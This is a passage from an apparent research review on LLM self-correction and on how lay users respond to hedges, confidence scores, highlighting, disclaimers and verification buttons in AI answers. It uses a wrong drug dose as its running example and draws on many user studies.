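But inserted errors are easier to catch than natural ones. When Tsui showed models their own errors as if someone else had made them, the models caught only 4% to 11%. A model that learned the flyby was in 1989 can reject a planted 1986, but one that wrote 1986 because it learned the wrong date has no correct date to check against.

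The errors that better models still make may also be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) finds that weaker models corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that the stronger model's errors are deeper. This fits the earlier finding that in larger models, a greater share of errors recur in every sample.

Huang and colleagues' objection therefore no longer holds for mathematics in general, since trained models can now find real faults in their own proofs. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers also report significant gains on planning puzzles without an outside checker. In both cases the model can check each step against the rules or the previous step. A date or a drug dose has no steps to check, so if the model misremembers one, rereading gives it little evidence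 of the error.

Newer training methods are meant to make the correction explicit. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to write a separate step marking the previous one as wrong, followed by a corrected version. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) fine-tunes reasoning models on a selection of their own critiques. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports gains of 15% to 31% from finding the faulty step and restarting just before it. But those gains relied on a perfect verifier, so they have the same weakness as the early studies that used an answer key.

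### Missed errors and invented faults

A critique, like repeated samples, can miss an error that the model has learned as fact. If the model has wrongly learned that Voyager 2 passed Neptune in 1986, it will probably answer "1986" to the verification question as well. A search would catch this unless it returned a page with the same mistake.

A critique can also invent a fault in a correct answer, and this cost grows as models improve. After SCoRe training, the model corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers and spoiled about 2.3% of its right ones. Here is what those rates would do to 1,000 answers:

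| Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 58 | 14 | +44 |
| 900 | 14.5 | 21 | −6.5 |

At these rates, revision spoils more answers than it fixes once the model is right more than about 86% of the time. A model would probably spoil fewer right answers on easier questions, so the threshold may be higher. But a developer whose assistant is usually right should measure both rates before having it revise everything.

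McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also invented more. To manage this trade-off, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose among them with a score that a developer can adjust to favour longer or shorter ones. A company could favour longer critiques for questions where a missed error would do more harm than a false alarm.

### Revising silently or showing the critique

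Most of the methods above revise the answer and discard the critique. This is good for the user when the correction is right. If the assistant correctly changes a date from 1986 to 1989 before the user sees the answer, the user doesn't need a warning about it.

However, silent revision doesn't mark the errors that remain. After Chain-of-Verification, about 29% of the facts in Llama's biographies were still unsupported, down from 44%, and the text didn't distinguish them from the supported ones. These errors were also likely the hardest to detect, since the model had probably given the same wrong answer twice. If developers advertise that their assistant checks its work, users may trust these errors more than they would have in the draft.

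An assistant could instead show the user any conflict it can't resolve. If it writes "1986" in the draft but answers "1989" to the verification question, and has no search tool, it could write, "I'm unsure of the year because my checks gave both 1986 and 1989." The user then knows which claim to look up. If the assistant can confirm the year with a search, it can correct the date.

Showing the model's full reasoning isn't a good substitute for flagging likely errors. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 models on school mathematics problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, the final answer was right even though the error remained in the reasoning. The models explicitly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. Someone who checked the reasoning would have found a mistake and perhaps rejected a right answer.

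### How people use explanations and critiques

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) report the best-known test with lay people in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. Each of 80 crowdworkers judged 20 claims, half of them true, that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw passages from Wikipedia, some saw ChatGPT's verdict on the claim with an explanation, and others saw two explanations, one for the claim and one against it.

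The last two columns of this table split the same claims by whether ChatGPT's single explanation gave the right verdict, which it did for 78% of them.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

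Overall, people were right 74% of the time with ChatGPT's explanations and 73% with passages, compared with 59% with neither. They were also faster with explanations, taking about one minute per claim instead of two and a half with passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people were less accurate with its explanations than with no help. They spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have noticed which explanations needed more care.

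Those who did reject a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself, as some of Kim and colleagues' participants did.

Showing people arguments both for and against a claim, instead of a single explanation, reduced overreliance on ChatGPT but increased underreliance. When the single explanation was wrong, seeing both sides raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56%. When it was right, seeing both sides lowered their accuracy from 87% to 73%. A model can argue for almost anything, so it invents faults in true claims. For example, ChatGPT argued against the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune by saying that scientists had discussed future missions, so more than one must have visited.

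That study had only 16 people per display and used a model from 2023, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. It asked people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from science news articles chosen to suit non-experts. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Participants worked faster with either an AI explanation or three relevant passages than with the full article. Those with passages judged about as accurately as those with the full article, but those with explanations missed more errors.

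Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify each extracted fact, so its explanations usually contained arguments for the errors. A critique is meant to point out errors, and tests of critiques seem to have had better results, but the participants weren't ordinary users. Saunders and colleagues tested paid labellers, who had practice in writing and criticising summaries and could read the original text. When a summary contained a deliberately hidden flaw, they found it 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% without. About as many of their criticisms were valid with help (71%) as without (73%), so the model's mistakes didn't mislead them much.

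McAleese and colleagues tested specialists, contractors with a median of five years' experience in the programming language Python. With CriticGPT's help, the contractors wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone. They often deleted its comments, and their reviews included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. A patient reading a critique of an answer about labetalol couldn't filter out invented faults this way, because spotting them takes the same knowledge as spotting a wrong dose.

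None of these experiments measured lay people's decisions after showing them a model's criticism of its own answer. Si and colleagues' two-sided display comes closest, and people who used it were no more accurate than people who read Wikipedia passages. This suggests that a critique for lay users should lead with the evidence. For example, a patient who knows no pharmacology can see that "500 mg" in the answer doesn't match "100 mg" in a quoted line from the prescribing information.

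People may also read such evidence if it is easy to reach. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants decided whether to accept a model's verdicts on claims, and could click to see two passages of evidence for each claim. About 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. Google users, by comparison, clicked a link in an AI summary in 1% of visits, but the study's participants had been asked to check the claims and had the evidence on the same screen.

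## How lay users respond to stated uncertainty

A patient who sees a wrong dose beside a quoted line from the leaflet can compare the two. If the assistant only writes "I'm not sure, but the starting dose of labetalol seems to be 500 mg", the patient knows the dose is doubtful but has nothing to check it against, and has to decide whether to ignore the doubt, look the dose up or ask a pharmacist.

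Researchers have tested hedges, percentages and coloured highlights on lay people. Stated doubt usually changes what people think of an answer but less often changes what they do. One display made people check less.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 American crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people couldn't answer and a quick search wouldn't settle. Participants could use any source they liked. Some had no AI help, and the others saw responses the researchers had collected from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong.

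One group saw these responses without hedges. For a second group, half the responses began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and for a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers hedged responses at random, so a hedged response was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Final answers right |
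|---|---|---|
| Responses without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the responses | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the responses | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% (without seeing its answers) | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced users' agreement with the assistant and significantly increased users' accuracy. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not significant, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant on either measure.

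The improvement came from the questions the AI got wrong. People who used the AI without hedges answered only 33% of these correctly, compared with 65% for people who had no AI. Hedges closed part of that gap, and first-person hedges closed more of it.

Randomly placed hedges helped because the AI was wrong half the time, so any reason to doubt it was useful. People without the AI did best. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, random hedges would do more harm than good.

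The comparison looks different within each group. This table shows how often people accepted the AI's answer, calculated from Kim and colleagues' exploratory estimates of accuracy:

| Wording | Right answer, no hedge | Right answer, hedged | Wrong answer, no hedge | Wrong answer, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92% | 89% | 56% | 48% |
| Impersonal | 95% | 83% | 67% | 52% |

Here the impersonal hedge had a larger effect on how people responded to the answers that carried it. People who saw the first-person hedge also accepted fewer wrong answers that had no hedge, so it seems to have made them warier of the whole system. They were less willing to use the system again, too.

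Participants' written comments fit this explanation. About 21% of those who saw "I'm not sure" attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw "It's not clear". The second group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. A developer who wants to mark one doubtful dose without discrediting the rest of the answer might therefore prefer impersonal wording. These differences are small and come from eight questions, so a developer would need to test them again.

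The hedges had a mixed effect on whether people checked the answers. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they clicked links. Within the first-person group, however, people reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

Hedges can have much larger effects when no explanation follows them. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, a simulated trivia task with no real model responses, people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a full explanation with links followed the hedge, and people accepted about half of the wrong answers that began with "I'm not sure". The tasks differ in other ways, but a fluent explanation may cancel much of the effect of the hedge before it.

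### What models know and what people think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches the reader. They showed 301 Americans answers from three models to multiple-choice or trivia questions. Each person estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was right.

With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than chance, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities on the same questions. So the internal probabilities contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations didn't convey. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the answers' accuracy.

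Steyvers and colleagues then rewrote the explanations at three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") and three lengths. People's estimates followed the stated confidence closely. Long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) also made people more confident than short ones (24 to 34 words), and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

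Long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC, a measure of this ability on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. An assistant's long answer about labetalol, a blood pressure drug, can make a wrong dose more believable even if it adds no evidence for it.

Participants had seen wording at all three levels of confidence, whether or not it matched the model's own confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as expected if people follow the wording and the wording reflects a useful signal. This shows that lay readers can understand a simple hedge when it is well chosen.

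But matching the wording to the model's confidence made no difference to how accurately participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. They picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

These participants had only the model's response and their own knowledge to go on. Someone who correctly doubts a dose of 500 mg still doesn't know that the right one is 100 mg. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people could search the web, and they had only two options, so rejecting a wrong answer left them with the right one. Both differences probably made it easier for people who doubted the model to answer correctly.

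### One percentage, a diagram or shaded words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared a single percentage for the whole response with more detailed displays. The 192 participants were Americans who had used language models. Nearly all had a university degree and none worked in medicine. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with access to responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong.

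Everyone saw the same text, but each group of 48 had a different display:

- no information about uncertainty
- a bar with one uncertainty percentage for the whole response
- a diagram of the reasoning, with a percentage for the main claim and for each argument for or against it
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain

These are the estimates for each group:

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Final answers right | Confidence in own answer, out of 5 |
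|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One percentage | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Diagram of the reasoning | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, and the researchers found no sign that the increase depended on whether the AI was right. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so agreeing with it more often couldn't improve accuracy much.

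The shading may have reassured people because most words had little of it. It was based on token probabilities, and GPT-4o mini had written out its reasoning in its response. As with the reasoning models described earlier, a model can then assign a high probability to a wrong answer because the answer follows from what the model has already written. A reader who sees red on a few minor words and none on the answer might conclude that the answer can be trusted. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others called it "visual noise".

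The diagram had a different effect, making people less confident in their final answers but also less likely to check. People who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They also said more often that they had based their answer on the AI.

The researchers suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking. It showed arguments on both sides with a number beside each, which can feel like the result of an investigation. But the model had produced all the arguments and numbers, so reading the diagram was not an independent check. One participant who saw it said they hadn't verified anything because the AI seemed to "summarize all key information".

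Stating uncertainty as a single percentage didn't significantly change how often people clicked or searched, although it did prompt some of them to check the response. One participant said that at around 50%, "I had to really dig."

This experiment made checking unusually easy, with links and a Google search panel prominent on the same page as each response. Many participants also said they already knew that AI makes mistakes. Even without an uncertainty display, participants clicked a link on more than half the questions, far more often than people who see Google's AI summaries do. Because checking was already so common, showing a percentage could not increase it much, while the diagram could replace a lot of it. The effects could be quite different for people who rarely check.

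The displays also differed in the source of their estimates, as well as in their level of detail. The shading used token probabilities, while the percentages came from asking the model how uncertain it was. The researchers did not calibrate any of the figures because they wanted to show people the kind of signal current systems might provide, so we can't tell whether a diagram with more accurate numbers would also discourage checking.

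Checking didn't guarantee the right answer. One participant reported carefully checking information with web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

### High and low confidence on the same answer

Warren and colleagues also tested flags in their experiment with the wrong labetalol dose. Most of the 5,151 participants saw a confidence indicator with the chatbot's answer. The indicator was a label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence in the answer accompanied by source icons. For the labetalol question, the low-confidence sentence was that not all the sources agreed. The rest of the participants saw only source icons or no indicator.

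Across all the confidence indicators, people rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when the stated confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The effect was about the same for right and wrong answers. People would therefore be slightly more doubtful of a wrong dose flagged as low-confidence than of one flagged as high-confidence.

A randomly assigned confidence label influenced people about as much as whether the answer was right, and neither influenced them much. Even for answers labeled low confidence, the average rating was well above the middle of the scale.

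The design of the indicator mattered little. Before learning whether the answer was right, people trusted answers with a simple label slightly more than those with a percentage. Their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between any two designs.

The experiment is large and its participants were chosen to resemble American adults in age, sex, race and education, which makes it the best evidence here on first impressions. But each person rated one screenshot of somebody else's question, with no link to open and no decision to make, so the results can't show whether anyone would have looked up the dose. People may also pay more attention to a label on an answer they need.

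### What people think "85% confident" means

To find out how people interpret these figures, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29. Suppose the assistant attaches "85% confident" to its answer about labetalol. The interviewees' explanations of such figures suggest at least four readings:

| What the reader takes 85% to mean | What they may conclude about the dose |
|---|---|
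| The chance that the answer is right | There is a 15% chance that it is wrong |
| The share of the answer that is accurate | Most of the answer is right, and the dose probably is too |
| How much of the answer comes from the source | The dose matches a source, whether or not the source is right |
| The model has already checked | There is no need to look it up |

Only the interpretation in the first row matches what developers mean by calibrated confidence. Even if training makes a stated confidence of 85% accurate in that sense, the figure can still mislead people who interpret it differently. Several interviewees switched between interpretations during the same conversation, so asking users whether they understand the number may not reveal a misunderstanding.

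The interviews with eight young people show that misunderstanding isn't limited to vague words such as "possible", but the sample is too small to show how common each reading is. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, although some objected that a percentage is vague without an explanation of where it came from.

Users disagreed about how confident an assistant needs to be. One wanted 100% confidence for anything about their own health, which an honest assistant could almost never give. That user would see 85% as a warning, while someone used to exam grades might find it reassuring.

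Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what a score represents and how the system calculated it. For example, an assistant could write, "About 15 in 100 answers like this one are wrong, and I haven't checked this dose against a source." That would rule out the most dangerous interpretation of the score, but their experiment didn't test such explanations.

People say they want to know when an assistant is unsure. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 AI users, 79% considered this important for health advice and 59% for everyday information such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they verified answers. They more often looked for information elsewhere or reviewed the chatbot's sources. Several interviewees saw low confidence as a reason to inspect the evidence and wanted sources next to the confidence score.

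### Highlighting doubtful passages

Other researchers have also tried highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer, with conflicting results.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested word-by-word uncertainty highlighting and two other interventions on 400 people, who solved logic problems from a law school entrance exam and estimated numbers from images. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), each intervention reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally didn't make people better at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. In some conditions, people became more confident after making a poor choice. Warren and colleagues add that highlighting made people more likely to reject right answers, and *PaperTrail* (2026) notes that such cues often slow users down.

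The opposite happened in the medical experiment, where agreement rose when words were shaded. The tasks and displays differed, so it is hard to say why. People may respond mainly to how much of the text is highlighted. If so, an answer covered in red would look worse than the same answer without highlighting, and one with a little red would look better. Highlighting would then improve decisions only when the amount and position of the colour match the errors.

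Highlighting can also show how accurate each part of an answer is, based on a separate fact-check. According to Warren and colleagues, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) found that this made answers easier to validate and increased trust compared with plain text. Higher trust is good only when it is warranted. In the Google experiment described earlier, orange highlights on doubtful sentences lowered trust slightly.

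Without help, lay readers have trouble deciding which passages to doubt. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark anything uncertain in three long AI responses on subjects they had heard of but didn't know well. Participants were suspicious of both very specific and vague details. When they knew little about a subject, they tended to doubt whole passages instead of particular claims. A patient who doubts a whole passage about a drug this way wouldn't know to check the maximum dose in particular.

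Mei and colleagues built a tool, U-Lens, that gathers doubtful content into a short list of things to inspect, most important first. It explains the concern with each item and suggests what to do. They compared it with a display of confidence cues alone, in a task where 18 participants had limited resources for checking a long response. With U-Lens, participants verified more efficiently, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding.

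Everyone in that comparison had some uncertainty display, so the advantage came from the tool's extra guidance. This suggests that a flag on the maximum dose should include a reason and a next step, such as "My sources give different maximum doses, so check the leaflet in the box." The study was small, however. Its participants had also been told to verify the response, so U-Lens may help less with users who don't intend to check.

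### Uncertainty in real conversations

Outside experiments, nobody asks users to rate an answer or choose between yes and no. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied what users wrote next in 489,283 real exchanges with assistants. People had shared most of these exchanges publicly or agreed to contribute them to research. The researchers used a language model to classify each reply. Replies that asked for a source or for confirmation, such as "Are you sure?", counted as "checking", and replies that disputed or corrected the answer counted as "challenging".

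When an answer contained a claim or recommendation, about 29% of replies checked or challenged it. Both reactions tended to be more common when the answer expressed uncertainty. This association was slightly stronger for checking than for challenging, and uncertainty was the only feature of the answers for which that difference was statistically clear.

Biswas and Lin's finding is weak evidence that hedges prompt people to check. Assistants probably hedge more on difficult questions, and the difficulty itself may lead users to ask for confirmation. The study controlled for subject, answer length and several other factors, but it couldn't control for everything that makes a question hard.

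The records also miss the most useful kinds of checking. They don't include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere, and the researchers left out answers that received no reply. If a patient reads "I'm not certain of this dose", closes the app and calls a pharmacist, the study misses that check. Asking the assistant "Are you sure?" counts as checking, although the same model may repeat the wrong dose.

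### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears when the studies are compared by outcome.

| Study | Opinion of the AI's answer | Checking | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges | Less confidence | No significant change in link clicks | Improved |
| Steyvers and colleagues, wording matched to the model's confidence | Better matched to accuracy | Not measured | No improvement |
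| *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, three displays | No significant change in confidence | Fell with the diagram | No significant change |
| Warren and colleagues, high or low confidence | Small change | Not measured | Not measured |

Stated uncertainty changes lay users' opinions most easily. Only one of the three studies that scored users' final decisions found an improvement, and the AI in that study was wrong half the time.

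The reliability of the stated uncertainty explains some of the remaining differences. Kim and colleagues hedged at random, and the figures in the experiment with four displays were uncalibrated. When Steyvers and colleagues selected cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. LACIE, which used training to link the wording to correctness, also had better results than most in its small human test. Accurate flags may not be enough, though, because Steyvers and colleagues' participants still made no better decisions.

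Wording matters because a hedge can lower users' opinion of one answer or of the whole assistant. A hedge is also a weaker warning when 100 words of confident explanation follow it, so a developer who wants users to notice it should probably keep doubtful answers short.

The stakes in these experiments were low even when the questions were medical, because no participant was going to take the drug. Warren and colleagues' participants rated medical answers as less accurate than gardening or physics ones, which suggests some extra caution. The researchers also think confidence indicators had less effect on medical questions, but their analysis found no significant difference between topics in the effect of high or low confidence. A real patient has more reason to heed a warning, but may also be in pain or in a hurry.

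People are more likely to act on stated doubt when they can check the answer easily, and a hedge is less useful if they have to leave the conversation and work out where to look. Kim and colleagues allowed web searches, and the experiment with four displays put a search panel beside the answer. In the later citation experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to good sources reduced acceptance of wrong answers even when the answers stated no doubt. But Biswas and Lin found a visible web address in only 1.3% of the answers they analysed for claims and recommendations, though their records may not have kept every source.

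Feedback could gradually teach users how much to rely on a flag. After Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust. But trust fell further on average when the stated confidence was high than when it was low. One interviewee said they would "probably not use AI again" if an assistant were confident and wrong.

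Users rarely get clear feedback on an assistant's answers in ordinary life. Someone who takes the wrong dose and feels dizzy may blame the illness. Users who do check the answers may learn to ignore the assistant's stated certainty if it is a poor signal, as some participants did when they noticed that it didn't match the quality of the answers. An experiment with one screenshot or eight questions can't show what users would learn about an assistant over months.

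### Wrong answers avoided and right answers lost

Kim and colleagues' estimates allow a rough calculation of when a hedge prevents more mistakes than it causes. In their experiment, a first-person hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 percentage points and of right answers by 3.0 points. An impersonal hedge reduced them by 15.2 and 11.7 points. The table applies these figures to the earlier example of 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The detector flags 160 answers, 70 of them wrong. For comparison, the table also shows the effect of hedging 160 answers at random, of which about 16 would be wrong.

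| Hedge | Which answers carry it | Fewer wrong answers accepted | More right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | The 160 the detector flags | 6 | 3 |
| Impersonal | The 160 the detector flags | 11 | 11 |
| First-person | 160 at random | 1 | 4 |
| Impersonal | 160 at random | 2 | 17 |

When the detector chooses which answers to hedge, the first-person hedge prevents about twice as many mistakes as it causes, and the impersonal hedge causes roughly as many as it prevents. When answers are chosen at random, both hedges cause more mistakes than they prevent. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, a first-person hedge is worthwhile when an answer has more than about a 26% chance of being wrong, and an impersonal hedge is worthwhile above about 43%.

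These thresholds fall quickly as wrong answers become more dangerous. If accepting a wrong dose is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, they drop to about 3% and 7%. By this arithmetic, an assistant that gets 10% of doses wrong should then hedge every dose. But people would probably stop noticing a hedge that appeared every time, and Kim and colleagues measured the effect of hedges when only half the answers had one.

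The figures are uncertain and leave out that first-person hedges seemed to make people warier of other answers too. They also count every rejected right answer as a loss, because in a yes-or-no experiment the participant then gives the wrong one. Outside such an experiment, a patient who doubts a correct dose of 100 mg would lose only a few minutes by calling a pharmacist, but could come to real harm by skipping the medicine.

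## Advice to check, disclaimers and required checks

A patient who doubts a dose of labetalol can call a pharmacist to check it, so an assistant could simply advise the call. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the right and wrong versions of the answer both advised consulting a healthcare professional, so the advice was no help in telling which version to doubt.

Warnings of this kind differ in how much they ask of the model and the user:

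| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Standing notice | "AI can make mistakes", under every answer |
| Warning about one answer | "I may have this dose wrong." |
| Specific advice | "Check the starting dose on the leaflet in the box before you take a tablet." |
| Required check | The app makes the patient open the leaflet before it shows the dose. |

A standing disclaimer appears on every answer, so it requires no error detection. To warn about a particular answer, the model needs some sign that the answer is doubtful. To give specific advice, it must also identify the doubtful claim and a source where the user can check it. If a check is required, the user no longer decides whether to do it.

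### Why a standing notice stops working

Putting the same notice on every answer may teach newcomers that AI makes mistakes, but it can't help anyone decide which answer to check. In the earlier example, 10% of the 1,000 answers were wrong, so 10% of the answers with a notice would be wrong. By comparison, 44% of the answers that the detector flagged were wrong.

People also respond less to a signal each time it repeats without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. A patient who has read fifty answers that seemed sound, each followed by the words "AI can make mistakes", has learned that ignoring the warning does no harm.

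Many readers miss a label even the first time they see it. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment with a short text on nutrition. Only about 42% of the people whose copy was labeled as AI-generated reported that it mentioned a source, and the label barely changed their ratings. A warning of error differs from a label about authorship, but it also depends on readers noticing a line beside the text.

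Moving a disclaimer or printing it in bold may not help much. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short paragraphs on finance, medicine and AI, with a plain or bold disclaimer at the end, a banner at the top, or no disclaimer. Placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. This is weak evidence, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for the bold one, so the question can't have measured influence well. Some participants took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which deserves a larger test because it would make the disclaimer harmful on a wrong answer.

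### How often models add medical disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted answers with a disclaimer such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The share fell from 26.3% for the one model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 1.0% for 2025.

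This may have harmed patients less than it seems. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a disclaimer to 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, so someone asking about labetalol would almost never have seen one. Sharma and colleagues also didn't count advice to consult a doctor, which is more useful to a patient than a statement about the model's qualifications. And because they queried the models through programming interfaces, they didn't count any notices that consumer apps display.

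Some disclaimers were informative. When GPT-4 Turbo interpreted mammograms, it added a disclaimer to 34% of its interpretations overall and to 52% of those in the most suspicious category. The difference reflects how serious the finding was, not how likely the model was to have misread the image. Sharma and colleagues recommend including a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapting it to the seriousness of the case. Adapting it would help, but if every answer had a disclaimer, users would soon treat it like any other permanent notice.

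Those models are now out of date, and counting disclaimers doesn't measure whether an assistant mentions the relevant danger. Healey and colleagues' insulin test is more recent and more informative, since it found that current models often failed to give parents the specific warning they needed.

### How an AI answer displaces "I don't know"

Someone who realizes they don't know the right dose has a reason to look it up. Once an assistant gives them an answer, they may no longer see a reason to check, so a warning has to give them one.

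*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to an AI. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and a model that answered nearly all the questions wrong.

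In the second experiment, with 310 people, participants without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, and those with it declined 3%. The last three experiments also measured accuracy. Among participants with no money at stake, 27.5% of responses were right without the AI and 9.2% with it, so the AI must have led some people away from right answers they would otherwise have given. In one experiment, participants also rated their confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

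Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Developers can use the same rule to discourage models from guessing. Its threshold is 50%, meaning that answering is better than declining, on average, only when the chance of being right is above 50%. These results come from the fourth experiment, in which participants saw a reminder of the payments at every question. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the shares of right answers and declined questions.

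| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no payments | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payments | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, payments | 8% | 16% | 76% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they got more of the questions right. They still did far worse than people without the AI, losing an average of 6 cents per question compared with half a cent. Showing the AI's answer automatically, as search engines do, had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

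The AI in these experiments was almost always wrong. If it had been right 90% of the time, it would have been sensible for people to give its answer instead of declining to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people would give up "I don't know" to the same degree in that case. The experiments also didn't test any warnings. But they suggest that lay users can't be relied on to doubt an AI's answers without prompting, even when a mistake costs them a little money.

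### An icon, an optional check and a required check

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, compared a warning with two kinds of check. They told 477 American adults that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them false information. One of its claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. For half the design, the assistant was chatty, and for the other half it was plainer. Participants also had one of four displays:

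- no way to verify the information
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button they could click to verify it
- a button they had to click before going on

People trusted the chatty version more. According to McVerry's *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (2026), the icon alone wasn't enough to offset this, and trust fell only among people who clicked a button. In the optional group, 61 of 122 people clicked, according to a Russian newspaper report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026). That report describes the icon as a verification button that didn't work. If so, people who saw only the icon were given the promise of a check rather than a warning, and the result would be weaker evidence against warning icons.

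As in Ding and colleagues' citation experiment, the people who chose to check may already have been suspicious. In another experiment, *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult questions and a chatbot that was right half the time, and recorded which web pages they opened. Some people checked everything and others checked nothing, and whether they checked depended mainly on their general trust in chatbots and hardly on the answer. The researchers measured trust after the task, so the experience of checking may have affected it, but the pattern suggests that an optional check mostly reaches people who are careful anyway.

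The required check addresses this problem because the researchers randomly assigned who had to click. Liao and Sundar conclude that acting on either kind of button makes the information seem less credible. If trust fell in the required group too, as this implies, self-selection can't be the whole explanation, though it could still exaggerate the effect in the optional group. Comparing the whole groups, including people who didn't click, could test this. If a check lowers everyone's trust equally and half the optional group uses it, the average fall in that group should be half the fall in the required group. A larger fall among people who chose to click than among those who had to would suggest self-selection.

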